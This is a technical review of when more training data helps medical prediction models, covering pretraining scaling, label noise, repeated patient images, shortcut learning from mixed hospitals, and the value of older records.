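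Improvements on the original collection carried over only partly to new datasets. According to the fitted formula, halving the supervised transformer's reducible loss on the original collection cut its reducible loss on new datasets by about 8% on average. For the self-supervised transformer, the average reduction was about 28%. A team that judges pretraining by results on its own hospital's data will therefore tend to overestimate the benefit at another hospital.

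ResNets generally had the lowest loss on the outside datasets, and the self-supervised transformer overtook the self-supervised ResNet only at very large model sizes. Part of the difference between these two self-supervised networks may come from their training objectives, because the ResNet learned to recognise when two segments came from the same patient's trace, while the transformer learned to fill in missing heartbeats.

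In *Pretraining Strategies and Scaling for ECG Foundation Models*, Al-Masud and Strodthoff (2026) avoided this problem by combining each of five self-supervised objectives with three architectures: a transformer, a convolutional network, and a structured state space model, which reads a signal in order and updates a compact summary as it goes. The state space model matched or beat the transformer under every objective, and did clearly better on most tasks. The convolutional network was competitive with the state space model under only one objective.

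They also pretrained on collections of 18,000 to 11 million ECGs, and most objectives still benefited from more data at the largest size. They suggest that a suitable architecture matters more than the amount of pretraining data alone. Their results show that both matter, but they didn't measure how many extra ECGs would match the advantage of a better architecture, so their suggestion remains a hypothesis.

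### Records of 118 million patients

The dialysis study left open whether models pretrained on much larger collections of patient histories could beat boosted trees. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that they can. The researchers, mostly from the records company Epic, trained a family of transformers called Comet on the histories of 118 million patients. Each history is a sequence of events such as diagnoses, prescriptions and laboratory results, and the models learn to predict the next event. Without any task-specific training, Comet can estimate a patient's risk of a stroke by simulating that patient's future many times and counting how often a stroke occurs.

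Waxler and colleagues first trained models of ten sizes, from two million to one billion parameters, to find the best way to divide computation between a larger model and more training data. The best model size grew in proportion to computation to the power 0.520, and the best number of tokens (the units in which the model reads events) to the power 0.512, so the two should grow at almost the same rate. Other studies found quite different balances.

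| Study | Growth in model size for 10 times the computing power | Growth in training data |
|---|---|---|
| Comet, health records | 3.3 times | 3.3 times |
| EHR-FM, health records | 2.2 times | 4.9 times |
| Intensive-care waveforms | 1.2 times | 8.2 times |
| ECGs, supervised ResNet | 1.6 times | 6.2 times |
| ECGs, supervised transformer | 1.3 times | 7.9 times |
| ECGs, self-supervised transformer | 5.4 times | 1.9 times |

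The EHR-FM figures come from *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025), and the ECG figures come from one of the outside datasets used by Li, Bonassi and colleagues. Changing only the training objective moved the transformer from one end of the range to the other, so a team can't assume that a balance found for one kind of model will hold for another.

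These balances concern computing power, and "more data" may mean more passes over the same patients' records. The largest Comet model trained on 1.7 trillion tokens, about twelve times the size of its training set, so even 118 million patients provided fewer new records than the researchers' formula called for.

In *Scaling laws for autoregressive foundation models on observational health event streams*, Fridgeirsson and Rijnbeek found a similar pattern in a much smaller collection, the records of 2.9 million Dutch patients. More training data kept reducing the error in predicting the next event, and with computing power fixed, the largest models did not do best. Numerical values such as laboratory results were much harder to predict than diagnosis codes or the time between events. They measured only how well the models predicted the next event, so their study doesn't show whether the improvement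 would help with any clinical task.

### Whether better event prediction means better clinical prediction

A model can improve at predicting the next event without becoming more useful to a doctor. Patients with a chronic disease receive the same diagnosis code visit after visit, so a model can score well by repeating it. *Foundation Models for Clinical Records at Health System Scale* warns that these repeats inflate performance when researchers don't separate them from new diagnoses.

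For Comet, the improvement did carry over. Waxler and colleagues tested models at different stages of training on hospital readmission, complications of diabetes and the events of a single visit. Clinical scores rose smoothly as the training loss fell, though some tasks began to improve only at a much lower loss than others. Al-Masud and Strodthoff likewise found that lower pretraining loss went with lower error on three ECG datasets, although elsewhere collection size had mixed effects on clinical performance. Both results are more encouraging than those for language models, where only 18 of 46 tasks improved predictably.

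Waxler and colleagues also compared Comet with regression, boosted trees and transformers trained separately for each task. The largest Comet model generally matched or beat the best of these across 78 tasks. Its AUC for readmission within 30 days was 0.770, compared with 0.717 for the best task-specific model. It also had the higher AUC for four of five sudden complications of chronic disease, such as asthma attacks, and for most outcomes in type 2 diabetes.

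Comet's results were weaker on other tasks. In patients treated for high cholesterol, it had a lower AUC than the task-specific models for every diagnosis tested. For predicting the first occurrence of a disease in the general population, where repeated codes can't help, it had a higher AUC than those models for only one of six diseases. It had a higher area under the precision-recall curve for all six, which may matter more here because fewer than 1.5% of patients developed each disease. Simulating more futures per patient improved these predictions, so some of the shortfall may come from too few simulations rather than too little training.

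The comparison doesn't establish whether Comet's data or its size produced the gains, because the larger models also trained on more tokens. It also doesn't measure performance in other health systems, because all the test patients came from the same pool of American health systems as the training patients. But it shows that a team whose records fit the model's format could sometimes do better with a pretrained model than by training its own.

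### How many labels pretraining saves

For a team that pays specialists by the case, the most useful measure of pretraining is how many labelled patients it replaces. Based on the formula from the waveform study, a network of 720 million parameters would need an estimated 4,986 labelled patients to reach an error of 0.32 (an AUC of 0.68) after 120,000 hours of pretraining, but only 1,949 after 36.3 million hours. This is a 61% reduction, or a break-even data factor of 2.6. Enlarging the network from 20 million to 720 million parameters, with pretraining fixed at 4.8 million hours, would reduce the number of labelled patients needed by 27%, a factor of 1.4.

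The 61% saving comes mostly from a longer training run, not from collecting more recordings. The collection contains 398,204 hours, so training on 36.3 million hours means going through it about 91 times, which takes more computing power but no new patients. The 61% is also a prediction. Li, Peng and colleagues checked the formula against a run of that length with their smallest network, not with the one in this example.

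In this formula, pretraining saves the same percentage of labels whatever accuracy the team wants. The ECG results suggest that this isn't always true. Al-Masud and Strodthoff plotted error against the number of labelled cases for five pretrained models detecting abnormal heart structure. One of them, DinoSR, had a relatively high error with few labelled cases but improved steeply and eventually overtook another, JEPA. The better choice between these two therefore depends on how many labelled cases a team has. A third model, CPC, had the lowest error at every size.

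A larger reduction in labelled data comes from ECG-CLIP, a model from Scripps Research in California. According to ICT&Health's *ECG foundation model predicts heart disease with less data* (2026), the researchers used more than 1.7 million ECGs from over 540,000 people and trained the model by pairing ECGs with clinicians' notes. They tested it on detecting heart attacks and two diseases of the heart muscle. HMP Global Learning Network reports that ECG-CLIP matched the next-best model with about 91% less hand-labelled data on average.

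That is equivalent to a break-even data factor of about 11, far above the one to two typical for new segmentation architectures. But the rival models differed from ECG-CLIP in more than the amount of pretraining. Some had learned from ECGs without notes, so part of ECG-CLIP's advantage may come from the notes. This would fit the chest X-ray study, in which labels taken from written reports improved MI2 without any new images.

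A brain-scan study in *Nature Medicine*, described in GMJ News' *Generalist AI Models Trained on Routine Hospital Imaging Improve Neurological Diagnosis* (2026), found that routine hospital scans were better pretraining data for a general model than curated research datasets. Hospital archives are also much larger. *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?* (2026) describes the encoders NeuroVFM, pretrained on 5.24 million scan volumes from routine care, and Neuro-SimCLR, pretrained on 44,958 scans from 11 public research datasets. Comparing models like these would not separate the effect of the scans' source from the effect of their number, or show how many labels either model saves.

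### Small networks for heart ultrasound

Some tasks don't need a large pretrained model. *Compute-Optimal Network Design for Echocardiography Myocardial Segmentation and Perfusion Quantification* trained U-Nets from scratch to outline the heart's chambers and muscle. The researchers fitted learning curves to results from 500, 1,000 and 5,000 images and used them to predict the loss of 15 networks at 10,000 images. The predicted losses ranked the networks in nearly the same order as the actual losses, with a rank correlation of 0.95.

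They used the curves to arrive at a network with 61,100 parameters. Its median Dice score for the heart muscle was 0.849, compared with 0.850 for a published network 240 times larger, and it did slightly better on the two chambers. The images come from only 500 patients, so the curve may be of little use for estimating the benefit of adding new patients.

The researchers also applied the curves to ultrasound with an injected contrast agent, for which they had only 25 patients. The curves still ranked the networks fairly well (a correlation of 0.79), but the predicted losses were off by a consistent amount. A team with very few labelled cases might therefore use a larger related dataset to choose a network, but not to predict how accurate it will be.

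### General-purpose language models

Instead of collecting more training data or improving the architecture, a team could give a patient's record or scan to a general-purpose language model and ask for a prediction. If the team supplies no examples, the model's accuracy doesn't depend on the number of labelled cases, so its learning curve is a horizontal line. The team then needs to find out how many labelled cases, if any number is enough, its own model would need to match that accuracy.

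Suppose a general-purpose model has an AUC of 0.75 on the hospital team's task. If the team's own model has a floor of 0.10 and an exponent of 0.5, it needs about 2,200 labelled scans to reach the same AUC. The team should use the general-purpose model if it has fewer scans than that, but it has 5,000, so it should keep its own. If the general-purpose model had an AUC of 0.83, switching to it would raise the team's AUC as much as doubling its labelled data.

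None of the studies above compared a general-purpose language model with a locally trained one on the same patients, so they don't show where that line is. Comet is the nearest case, since it also makes predictions without training on the task. It did better than local models on some outcomes and worse on others. But Comet was trained on coded medical histories like those in its tests, so its results are a poor guide to how a model trained mainly on general text would perform. A team would need labelled cases from its own patients to test a language model, and should check calibration as well as AUC.

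## Why a learning curve flattens

Suppose a hospital team labels 5,000 more scans from its own archive and the AUC rises only from 0.80 to 0.805. The learning curve has almost flattened, but the team can't tell from this alone whether it needs a new kind of measurement, more careful labels, scans of more patients or a larger network. The scans all come from one source here because mixing hospitals causes other problems.

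### Comparing training and test error

Plotting the model's error on its own training cases beside the learning curve is a simple first check of whether more data would help. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (Loog and Viering, 2022) mentions this plot as a way to detect overfitting. A flexible model trained on few cases fits them closely but does much worse on new patients. As the training set grows, the model can no longer fit every case, so training error rises while test error falls. Once the two are almost equal, more cases of the same kind can't help much.

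| Training error (1 − AUC) | Test error (1 − AUC) | Likely causes | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 0.20 | Model too small, wrong labels or missing information | A larger model, then the labels, then new measurements |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | Too few distinct patients or too few with the disease | The number of patients and events, not images |

The check works best for models that can't memorise their training cases, such as logistic regression with ten predictors. A large network can reach almost zero training error even when many labels are wrong or the inputs lack the necessary information. A wide gap therefore doesn't rule out either cause, and the team has to test for both directly.

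### Missing information

Popovici, Chen and colleagues (*Effect of training-sample size and classification difficulty*, 2010) measured gene activity in biopsies from 230 breast cancers. They used it to predict whether a tumour had oestrogen receptors (ER-positive) or lacked them (ER-negative), and whether chemotherapy before surgery would remove all the invasive cancer, known as a complete response. They also predicted complete response among ER-negative tumours only. For each of the three tasks, they combined five ways of selecting genes with eight classification methods, then drew a learning curve for the best of the 40 models.

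| Task | Gene measurements clearly linked to the outcome | AUC of the 40 models on later patients | Learning curve of the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ER status | 1,502 | 0.875 to 0.939 | Flat by 80 to 100 patients |
| Complete response, all tumours | 252 | 0.61 to 0.80 | Still rising at 220 patients |
| Complete response, ER-negative tumours | 5 | 0.34 to 0.62 | Barely moving from 25 to 85 patients |

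Two of the curves are nearly flat, but for different reasons. The ER model levelled off because the task is easy and the model was already close to its best. The model for ER-negative tumours was still poor when its curve flattened. Popovici and colleagues suggest that there were either too few patients to estimate the curve or too little information in the genes. The small number of informative measurements supports the second explanation, but that number also depends on sample size, and the training set had only 50 ER-negative patients.

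The model may have improved with more training data largely by learning to recognise ER status, which a routine laboratory test already provides. A complete response occurred in 54% of the ER-negative training patients and 7.5% of the ER-positive ones. Among these patients, ER status alone would give an AUC of about 0.79, close to the 0.805 that the best gene-based model achieved on later patients.

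Missing information sets a minimum error that more data can't reduce, and in a simple case we can calculate it. Suppose 30% of patients with identical measurements respond to a drug. The best possible prediction for each of them is 0.30, which has an average squared error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. According to *Learning Curve Theory* (2021), a model that predicts the observed share among n such patients has an additional error of 0.21/n. After 100 patients this is 0.0021, so adding more patients can barely reduce the total error.

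A team can test for missing information by recording a promising new measurement for some of its existing patients, then training the same model with and without it. The epilepsy researchers proposed this as the next step after their curve levelled off. A different classification method is less likely to help. In the breast-cancer study, choice of method had a modest effect, and simple linear methods were among the five best models for every task.

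### Wrong labels in the training set

Labels in large medical collections can be unreliable. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two radiologists each reviewed 120 X-rays from each of two public collections. A program had extracted the labels from written reports, and each radiologist agreed with fewer than 60% of them. Some of the images were hard to read. When the radiologists disagreed with each other, usually one accepted the label and the other saw no disease or couldn't tell.

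More data can average out labelling errors that occur at random. Suppose chance reverses a fraction η of the labels in a yes-or-no task. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, shows that a model's expected error rate on those labels is

measured error = η + (1 − 2η) × true error

The model with the lowest true error also has the lowest expected error on the noisy labels, but the differences between models shrink to 1 − 2η times their true size, where η is the fraction of labels that are wrong. Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many cases, so the number needed grows as 1/(1 − 2η)². A team needs about 1.6 times as many cases when 10% of labels are wrong, 2.8 times as many at 20%, and 25 times as many at 40%. These factors come from a mathematical guarantee and are only a rough guide to how many more cases a team will need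 in practice.

Random errors can still make a model poorly calibrated, however much data it is trained on. If 10% of labels are wrong, a patient with a true risk of 2% has an 11.6% chance of a positive label, and the model will learn to predict 11.6%. The errors preserve the ranking of patients but make the predicted probabilities wrong. This may help explain why corrupted outputs raised the floor in the translation experiments, where the score depended on predicted probabilities.

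More data can't average out consistent labelling mistakes. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) found that dust spots and lens artefacts in retinal photographs used to detect diabetic eye disease resembled lesions, and caused the same disagreements between specialists on many images. If a labeller always marks such a spot as disease, a model will learn to do the same, and more labels from that person will reinforce the error.

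### Wrong labels in the test set

Errors in the test labels limit the score of even a perfect model. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and the labels wrongly list 2% of the healthy patients, or 18 people, as ill. A perfect model identifies only 100 of the 118 patients labelled ill, so its measured sensitivity, the share of those patients it finds, is 85%. If it ranks the 18 mislabelled people like any other healthy patients, its AUC is 0.92. For a disease that affects 1% of patients, the same error rate would reduce the measured sensitivity to 34%.

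Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated this problem for labels that language models extract from radiology reports. When 10% of patients were ill and 10% of healthy patients were labelled ill, a perfect model had a measured sensitivity of about 53%. (The abstract gives this figure for a 5% labelling error, but the calculation above gives 69% in that case.) When most patients are ill, labels that miss cases reduce measured specificity in the same way.

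When a learning curve flattens near the level at which experts agree, the test labels may be limiting the measured performance. In *3D Regression Neural Network for the Quantification of Enlarged Perivascular Spaces* (2018), a network measured enlarged fluid spaces around blood vessels in brain scans. Its agreement with visual scores rose from 0.30 with 40 scans to 0.66 with 200 and 0.74 with 1,000, where 1 is perfect, and then stopped improving. A team could have a second expert score the same scans to find out whether the scores or the network set the limit. If the two experts also agree at about 0.74, the network may be better than that figure suggests.

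Errors in test labels can hide a model's improvement. Krause and colleagues had three retina specialists grade 1,958 test photographs separately, then discuss every disagreement until they reached a consensus. Sharper images raised the AUC for detecting mild or worse disease from 0.952 to 0.984 when measured against the consensus, but by less than 0.01 against the specialists' original majority vote, which had labeled 58 of the 125 mild cases healthy. For moderate or worse disease, however, sharper images raised the AUC more against the majority vote (0.026) than against the consensus (0.018), so the effect of better labels depends on which cases were mislabeled.

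Poor labels can also lead a team to choose the wrong model. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues, 2022) compared two classifiers of everyday photographs on a validation set with 40% of its labels wrong. The first classifier scored higher on those labels, 46.5% to 45.9%, but the second scored higher on correct labels, 69.9% to 65.8%. The errors were more likely on some images than others, so the result that random errors preserve the ranking did not apply.

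### Relabelling or adding cases

Krause and colleagues report that consensus grades for 0.22% of their images substantially improved their model. They used those grades to choose the model's settings, not to correct the training labels. They also changed the image resolution, architecture and amount of training data, so the study doesn't show whether relabelling is better than collecting more photographs.

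The formula for random errors can be used to roughly compare checking old labels with labelling new scans. Suppose 10% of the team's 5,000 labels are wrong, and checking an old scan costs as much as labelling a new one. The 5,000 scans are then worth about as much as 3,200 perfectly labelled ones. Checking them all would raise this to 5,000, while labelling 5,000 new scans with the same error rate would raise it to 6,400. If 20% of the labels are wrong, checking still raises the total to 5,000, but adding new scans raises it to only 3,600. The two options break even when about 15% of labels are wrong. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) cites a related result by Khetan and Oh, who found that once annotators are accurate enough, one label per case works better than several.

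Checking labels is more worthwhile if the team can find the errors without rereading every scan. Bernhardt and colleagues ranked images by how strongly a trained network's prediction contradicted the existing label, and gave lower priority to ambiguous images that would need several readers. In their simulations on photographs and chest X-rays, this was up to four times as effective as checking images at random. At that rate, the hospital team could correct its 500 wrong labels with about 1,250 checks, and its dataset would go from being worth 3,200 perfectly labelled scans to being worth 5,000. Labelling 1,250 new scans instead would raise that figure only to 4,000. The estimate of 1,250 checks is optimistic, because the last errors are usually the hardest to find.

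Changing how a network is trained may help more than either. In another of Bernhardt and colleagues' experiments on photographs, 30% of the training labels were wrong. A network trained from scratch was 64.1% accurate with those labels and 73.6% with correct ones. A network first pretrained on unlabelled images reached 78.7% with the partly wrong labels and 80.7% with correct ones.

For segmentation, the value of better labels seems to depend on dataset size. Jaus, Marinov and colleagues (*Good Enough?*, 2025) replaced the outlines in four collections of abdominal CT scans with predictions from seven models of varying quality. They trained the same network on each version and scored it against the original outlines. In the collections of 100 and 200 scans, improving outlines that were already good still helped considerably. In the collection of 5,200, the benefit levelled off early. This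 suggests that more scans can make up for imperfect outlines, but the collections also differ in other ways, and the original outlines in the largest one were themselves mostly computer-generated.

When Jaus and colleagues used the flawed outlines only for pretraining and then adapted the network to carefully labelled scans, the flaws hardly mattered. A team with limited specialist time should therefore spend it on labelling the test set and the final training cases.

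The best choice of labels also depends on the budget. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compared good labels at $1 each with weaker ones at $0.10 on five language tasks. With $64 or less, it was best to buy only weak labels, and with more than $1,024, only good ones. In between, a mixture was often best. The amounts won't carry over to medicine, but we would expect this pattern if error falls quickly at first with cheap labels and then levels off higher than it would with good ones.

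### Repeated images of the same patients

Ten images of one patient contain less information than one image from each of ten patients. For an average, such as mean tumour size, statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of images per patient and ρ is the correlation between two images of the same patient. Dividing the number of images by the design effect gives the number of independent images that would estimate the average equally well. With ten images per patient and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so 10,000 images from 1,000 patients are equivalent to about 1,800 independent images. Even an unlimited number of images of the same patients would be equivalent to no more than 2,000.

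The formula is exact for averages when every patient has the same number of images, but it is only a guide to learning, because a network learns many patterns at once and each has its own correlation. For example, two scans of the same patient show almost the same anatomy, but the position and image noise may differ considerably.

*Comparing multi-image and image augmentation strategies for deep learning-based prostate segmentation* (Fransson, 2024) tested the effect directly, using MRI scans from men who were scanned at each radiotherapy treatment for prostate cancer. The table gives median Dice scores on 11 other patients for a U-Net that processes one slice at a time.

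| Training data | Total scans | Prostate | Bladder | Rectum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 patients, 1 scan each | 5 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| The same 5 scans with augmentation | 5 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| 5 patients, 5 scans each | 25 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 20 patients, 1 scan each | 20 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

Twenty scans from 20 patients worked better than 25 scans from five. Augmentation, which needs no extra labelling, helped more than the repeated scans for the prostate and bladder, but less for the rectum. Fransson suggests that repeated scans may be more useful for organs that change more from day to day.

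A team can run a similar test on its own data by keeping all its patients but removing half of each patient's images. If the test error hardly changes, the team should label images from new patients instead of more images from the same patients.

### Small models and rare outcomes

If a larger version of the network reduces both training and test error, the old network was too small, as some of the speech recognisers were. If the larger network reduces only the training error, it is probably memorising cases, and the old network's size was not the problem.

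A curve can also look flat because new cases rarely include the outcome. *Multi-task Learning for Chest X-ray Abnormality Classification on Noisy Labels* (2019) trained a network on X-rays from up to 39,302 patients and drew separate curves for different findings. The gain in AUC from additional images varied widely between findings and was largest for masses, at 0.027.

A learning curve can flatten because few of the added patients have the outcome. Plotting performance against the number of patients with the outcome, instead of the total number, makes this easier to see. The team can then search the archive for more patients with the outcome. The disease will be more common in the resulting training set than among ordinary patients, so the team must then recalibrate the model on an ordinary sample.

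### When the metric stops improving first

Sometimes a model is still improving, but the chosen metric captures little of the improvement. In *A deep learning based method for left ventricular strain measurements*, a network measured how the heart muscle deforms as it beats. Training on more than 100 to 200 patients had little effect on accuracy but reduced the share of examinations that the network failed to process. The accuracy figures exclude those examinations, which may make the networks trained on fewer patients look slightly better than they are.

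The Dice score has a similar weakness for large organs, because most of the pixels lie well inside the outline and are easy to classify. Jaus and colleagues also calculated Surface Dice, which measures agreement along the boundary. On a collection of 1,000 CT scans, replacing the smallest version of STU-Net with the largest raised the Dice score from 0.915 to 0.922 and Surface Dice from 0.786 to 0.808, about three times as much. In radiotherapy planning, the boundary determines which tissue receives radiation, so a team that looked only at the Dice score could stop collecting data too early.

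### When more cases make the model worse

More data of the same kind can increase the error even on average, not just through an unlucky sample. One of the two main patterns Loog and Viering describe is peaking, a temporary rise in error. Researchers first observed it in 1989 in a linear classifier. The error of this classifier often peaks when the number of training cases is about equal to the number of inputs, because small changes in the data can then greatly alter the fitted model. A team using such a classifier with 200 laboratory measurements might therefore see it get worse as the training set approaches 200 patients. Regularisation, which penalises large coefficients, can prevent the peak if the team tunes it carefully.

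In dipping, the error rises and never recovers, even with unlimited data. Loog and Viering explain that this happens only when the model can't represent the true pattern and the loss minimised in training differs from the measure used for evaluation. For example, a linear model trained to minimise squared error may shift its boundary to fit a few extreme patients and misclassify more of the ordinary ones. A more flexible model, or a loss closer to the evaluation measure, may solve the problem.

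The irregular curves in *LCDB 1.1* come from real datasets, and rescaling the inputs rarely fixed them, although Loog and Viering note that many practitioners dismiss such curves as artificial. Quadratic discriminant analysis, the method behind the flat ER curve in the breast-cancer study, was one of the worst, with irregularities in 45.7% of its curves. A simple safeguard is to keep the old model after each round of data collection and replace it only if the new one is significantly better on validation data, though this may make the team slower to adopt real improvements.

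## Why data from other hospitals or earlier years can lower performance

Once a hospital team has labelled all its recent scans, it can get more only from other hospitals or its own older archives. Adding these scans makes the training set larger but less representative of the patients on whom the team will use the model. The learning-curve formula accounts only for the increase in size.

A simple calculation shows how the two changes compete. Suppose a hospital estimates a patient's risk of death from the share of deaths among n similar patients. If the true risk is p, the estimate has an average squared error of σ²/n, where σ² = p(1 − p). The hospital then adds m patients from elsewhere, whose true risk differs by d. The error due to chance falls to about σ²/(n + m), but the estimate is now off by d·m/(n + m) on average. The total squared error falls only if

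d² < σ²·(1/n + 1/m)

Suppose the true risk is 20% at the hospital and 23% elsewhere, so d² is 0.0009, and 300 outside patients are available. If the hospital has 100 patients of its own, the right-hand side is 0.0021, so adding the outside patients improves the estimate. If it has 1,000, the right-hand side is 0.0007, so adding them makes the estimate worse. Adding only 200 outside patients to the 1,000 would still help slightly, because they would carry less weight in the combined estimate. The formula is only a guide, because a real model estimates many risks at once, each with its own d.

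### How a model can learn the hospital instead of the disease

Mixing hospitals can also create a spurious correlation that neither site's data had alone. Suppose 20% of the hospital team's 5,000 scans show a tumour, and the team adds 5,000 scans from a screening clinic where only 4% do. The hospital then supplies 1,000 of the 1,200 scans with tumours but only 4,000 of the 8,800 without. A model that recognised only where each scan came from would therefore have an AUC of 0.69 on a test set with the same mixture, but 0.50 on scans from either site alone.

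A real network would combine this hospital shortcut with signs of disease. It would raise the predicted risk for everyone at the hospital, causing more false alarms, and lower it for everyone at the clinic, causing more missed tumours. The AUC on the combined test set could still rise, so the team should also calculate it for each site.

Taking the site into account can be correct, because a patient at the hospital is more likely to have a tumour than one at the clinic, and a well-calibrated model should reflect that. The shortcut does harm when the team applies one decision threshold at both sites, when the mix of patients changes, or when a third hospital's scans look like the clinic's.

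The shortcut is possible only when images reveal their source, as chest X-rays do. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, trained networks to identify which of four public collections an X-ray came from. A network given only the central 8 by 8 pixels of each image was right 73% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Networks trained only to detect disease had also learned information about the source. A simple classifier using their internal features could identify the source almost perfectly, even for collections absent from training, but could identify the disease only 70% to 80% of the time.

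Tables of measurements can reveal their source too. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* (Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) compares intensive-care records from Dresden and Boston. One blood-chemistry value, the anion gap, was missing for 72% of patients at one hospital and for less than 1% at the other.

### Combining chest X-ray collections

Compton and colleagues then measured how often adding data from a second hospital lowers performance. They trained the same network, DenseNet121, to detect each of nine labels, first on one collection and then on that collection plus another. This gave 108 combinations of label, original collection and added collection. They divided the test patients into four groups, those with and without the disease at each of the two hospitals, and recorded the accuracy in the worst-performing group.

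Adding the second collection lowered this worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 combinations (43%), even though the test patients came from the same two hospitals as the enlarged training set, which favoured the addition. When the researchers cut the combined training set to the size of the original, accuracy fell in 51% of combinations, so part of the benefit of adding a hospital came simply from having more images.

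| Collection added | Images | With pneumonia | With oedema | Additions that lowered worst-group accuracy | The same, after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 243,000 | 6.8% | 11.8% | 33% | 11% |
| CheXpert | 192,000 | 2.4% | 26.0% | 37% | 30% |
| NIH | 113,000 | 1.3% | 2.1% | 59% | 22% |
| PadChest | 100,000 | 4.8% | 1.2% | 44% | 15% |

The errors are consistent with the networks using a patient's hospital as a shortcut for predicting disease. In 37 of the 47 harmful cases, accuracy rose for patients whom this shortcut would classify correctly and fell for those it would misclassify. A general drop in disease predictions would not explain this pattern, because it would have raised accuracy for healthy patients at the hospital with more disease, and their accuracy fell.

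Worst-group accuracy is a strict measure, however. Its median was only 0.16 for pneumonia, so the network typically misclassified most patients in the worst group. A separate decision threshold for each hospital might recover some of the loss. Zech and colleagues reported in 2018 that training on two hospitals raised average accuracy and AUC on a combined test set. Both findings can be true, because an average can improve while one group does worse, and the shortcut itself can raise a combined AUC.

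One remedy is to balance the collections by discarding healthy images from the one with less disease until the prevalence matches. Balancing improved results for 45 of the 47 additions that had lowered performance, but only 33 of those 45 then produced a better model than training on one hospital's data. It also worsened results for 26 of the 61 additions that had helped, probably because it discards so much data. To match the pneumonia rate in MIMIC-CXR, for example, a team would have to cut the NIH collection from 113,000 images to about 22,000.

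Balancing can also fail because it removes only the overall link between hospital and disease. The two can remain linked among images that look alike when the hospital can't be fully determined from the image. Compton and colleagues found that balancing failed most often for atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), where the network's features were also the least informative about the hospital.

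The researchers kept the architecture and training recipe fixed throughout, so their results don't show whether a different network would rely less on the shortcut. They suggest trying larger networks and stopping training when worst-group accuracy peaks.

### Choosing hospitals by similarity

The effect of adding a hospital's data depends on which hospital receives it. Shen and colleagues trained logistic regression, boosted trees and a recurrent neural network to predict death in intensive care at 12 American hospitals, with 1,500 training patients and 400 test patients from each. Adding one hospital's patients to the training set raised the AUC of logistic regression by 0.08 at a second hospital and lowered it by 0.01 at a third. The fall could easily be due to chance, since the 400 test patients at most of these hospitals include only 20 to 40 deaths.

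The small number of deaths in some hospitals' data may also explain some of the gains. At one hospital, only 1.9% of patients died, so a training set of 1,500 patients had about 28 deaths. When tested there, a model trained only on another hospital's patients had an AUC 0.06 higher than a model trained on the hospital's own patients.

Changing the architecture did not remove the differences between hospitals. When the researchers trained a model at one hospital and tested it at another, the hospital pairs that gave poor results with logistic regression tended to give poor results with boosted trees too, with a correlation of 0.76. The correlation between boosted trees and the recurrent network was weaker, at 0.47.

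Shen and colleagues looked for a way to predict, before training the full model, which hospitals' data would be useful. Their best method uses a classifier to measure similarity. A team trains a logistic regression to distinguish its own patients' records from those of a candidate hospital. For each of the candidate hospital's patients, the classifier predicts the probability that the record came from that hospital, and the team averages these probabilities. An average near 0.5 means that the classifier can't distinguish the two groups, and an average near 1 means that they differ clearly.

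Across all pairs of hospitals, the score correlated only weakly with the change in AUC (−0.30), accounting for about 9% of the variation. That figure is for training at one hospital and testing at another, not for adding data. Differences in age, sex, race and death rates had no significant correlation with the change in AUC. The score's correlation may be weak partly because a plain logistic regression can detect that one hospital's patients have higher lactate levels, but not that the same lactate level carries a different risk there, which is the kind of difference d represents in the formula above.

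A team could at least calculate the score from a small sample before negotiating for the full dataset. Scores calculated from only 50 records correlated at 0.955 with those calculated from 2,000, and leaving out the outcomes made almost no difference.

Shen and colleagues tested the score by adding three hospitals at a time. The table shows the results for logistic regression at one of their two example hospitals.

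| Training data | AUC at the original hospital |
|---|---|
| The hospital's own patients | 0.842 |
| Plus the three most similar hospitals | 0.855 |
| Plus a mixture of all the other hospitals | 0.842 |
| Plus the three least similar hospitals | 0.826 |

(The paper's text attributes both 0.855 and 0.826 to the least similar hospitals, but its previous sentence makes clear that the higher figure belongs to the most similar ones.)

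Even the most similar outside patients each helped much less than a local patient. If the floor is 0.10 and the exponent 0.5, the hospital could have reached an AUC of 0.855 with about 1,000 more patients of its own, instead of 4,500 from elsewhere. This estimate is sensitive to the assumed floor, and the differences in AUC are small for a test set of this size. Still, a team comparing the price of outside data with that of a new architecture should not count each outside patient as equal to a local one.

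### Older records

A hospital's old records can differ from its current ones because coding rules, treatments and equipment change. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, tested whether teams should discard old records. For each date in eight datasets, they trained one model on all the data up to that date and another on only the last four periods (years, or months for COVID-19). They trained a third on a random sample of all the data up to that date, the same size as the recent set. They tested all three on later periods.

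Old data usually helped or did no harm. As the models aged, those trained on the full history performed at least as well as those trained on recent data in every dataset but one. For intensive care, liver transplants, chest X-rays and one regional COVID-19 dataset, the full history's advantage came from having more patients, because the random sample of the history did about as well as the recent data. A team that retrains every year has less reason to keep old records, because when the test patients came from the latest training period, recent data did as well as the full history or slightly better for intensive care, liver transplants and chest X-rays.

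The exception was a national dataset of 941,140 people in hospital with COVID-19, where recent data did better however old the model was. The disease and its treatment were changing from month to month. The dataset also has few variables, and a sample of the historical data worked as well as all of it. This suggests that the learning curve had already flattened, so more patients could add little and recency mattered more than size.

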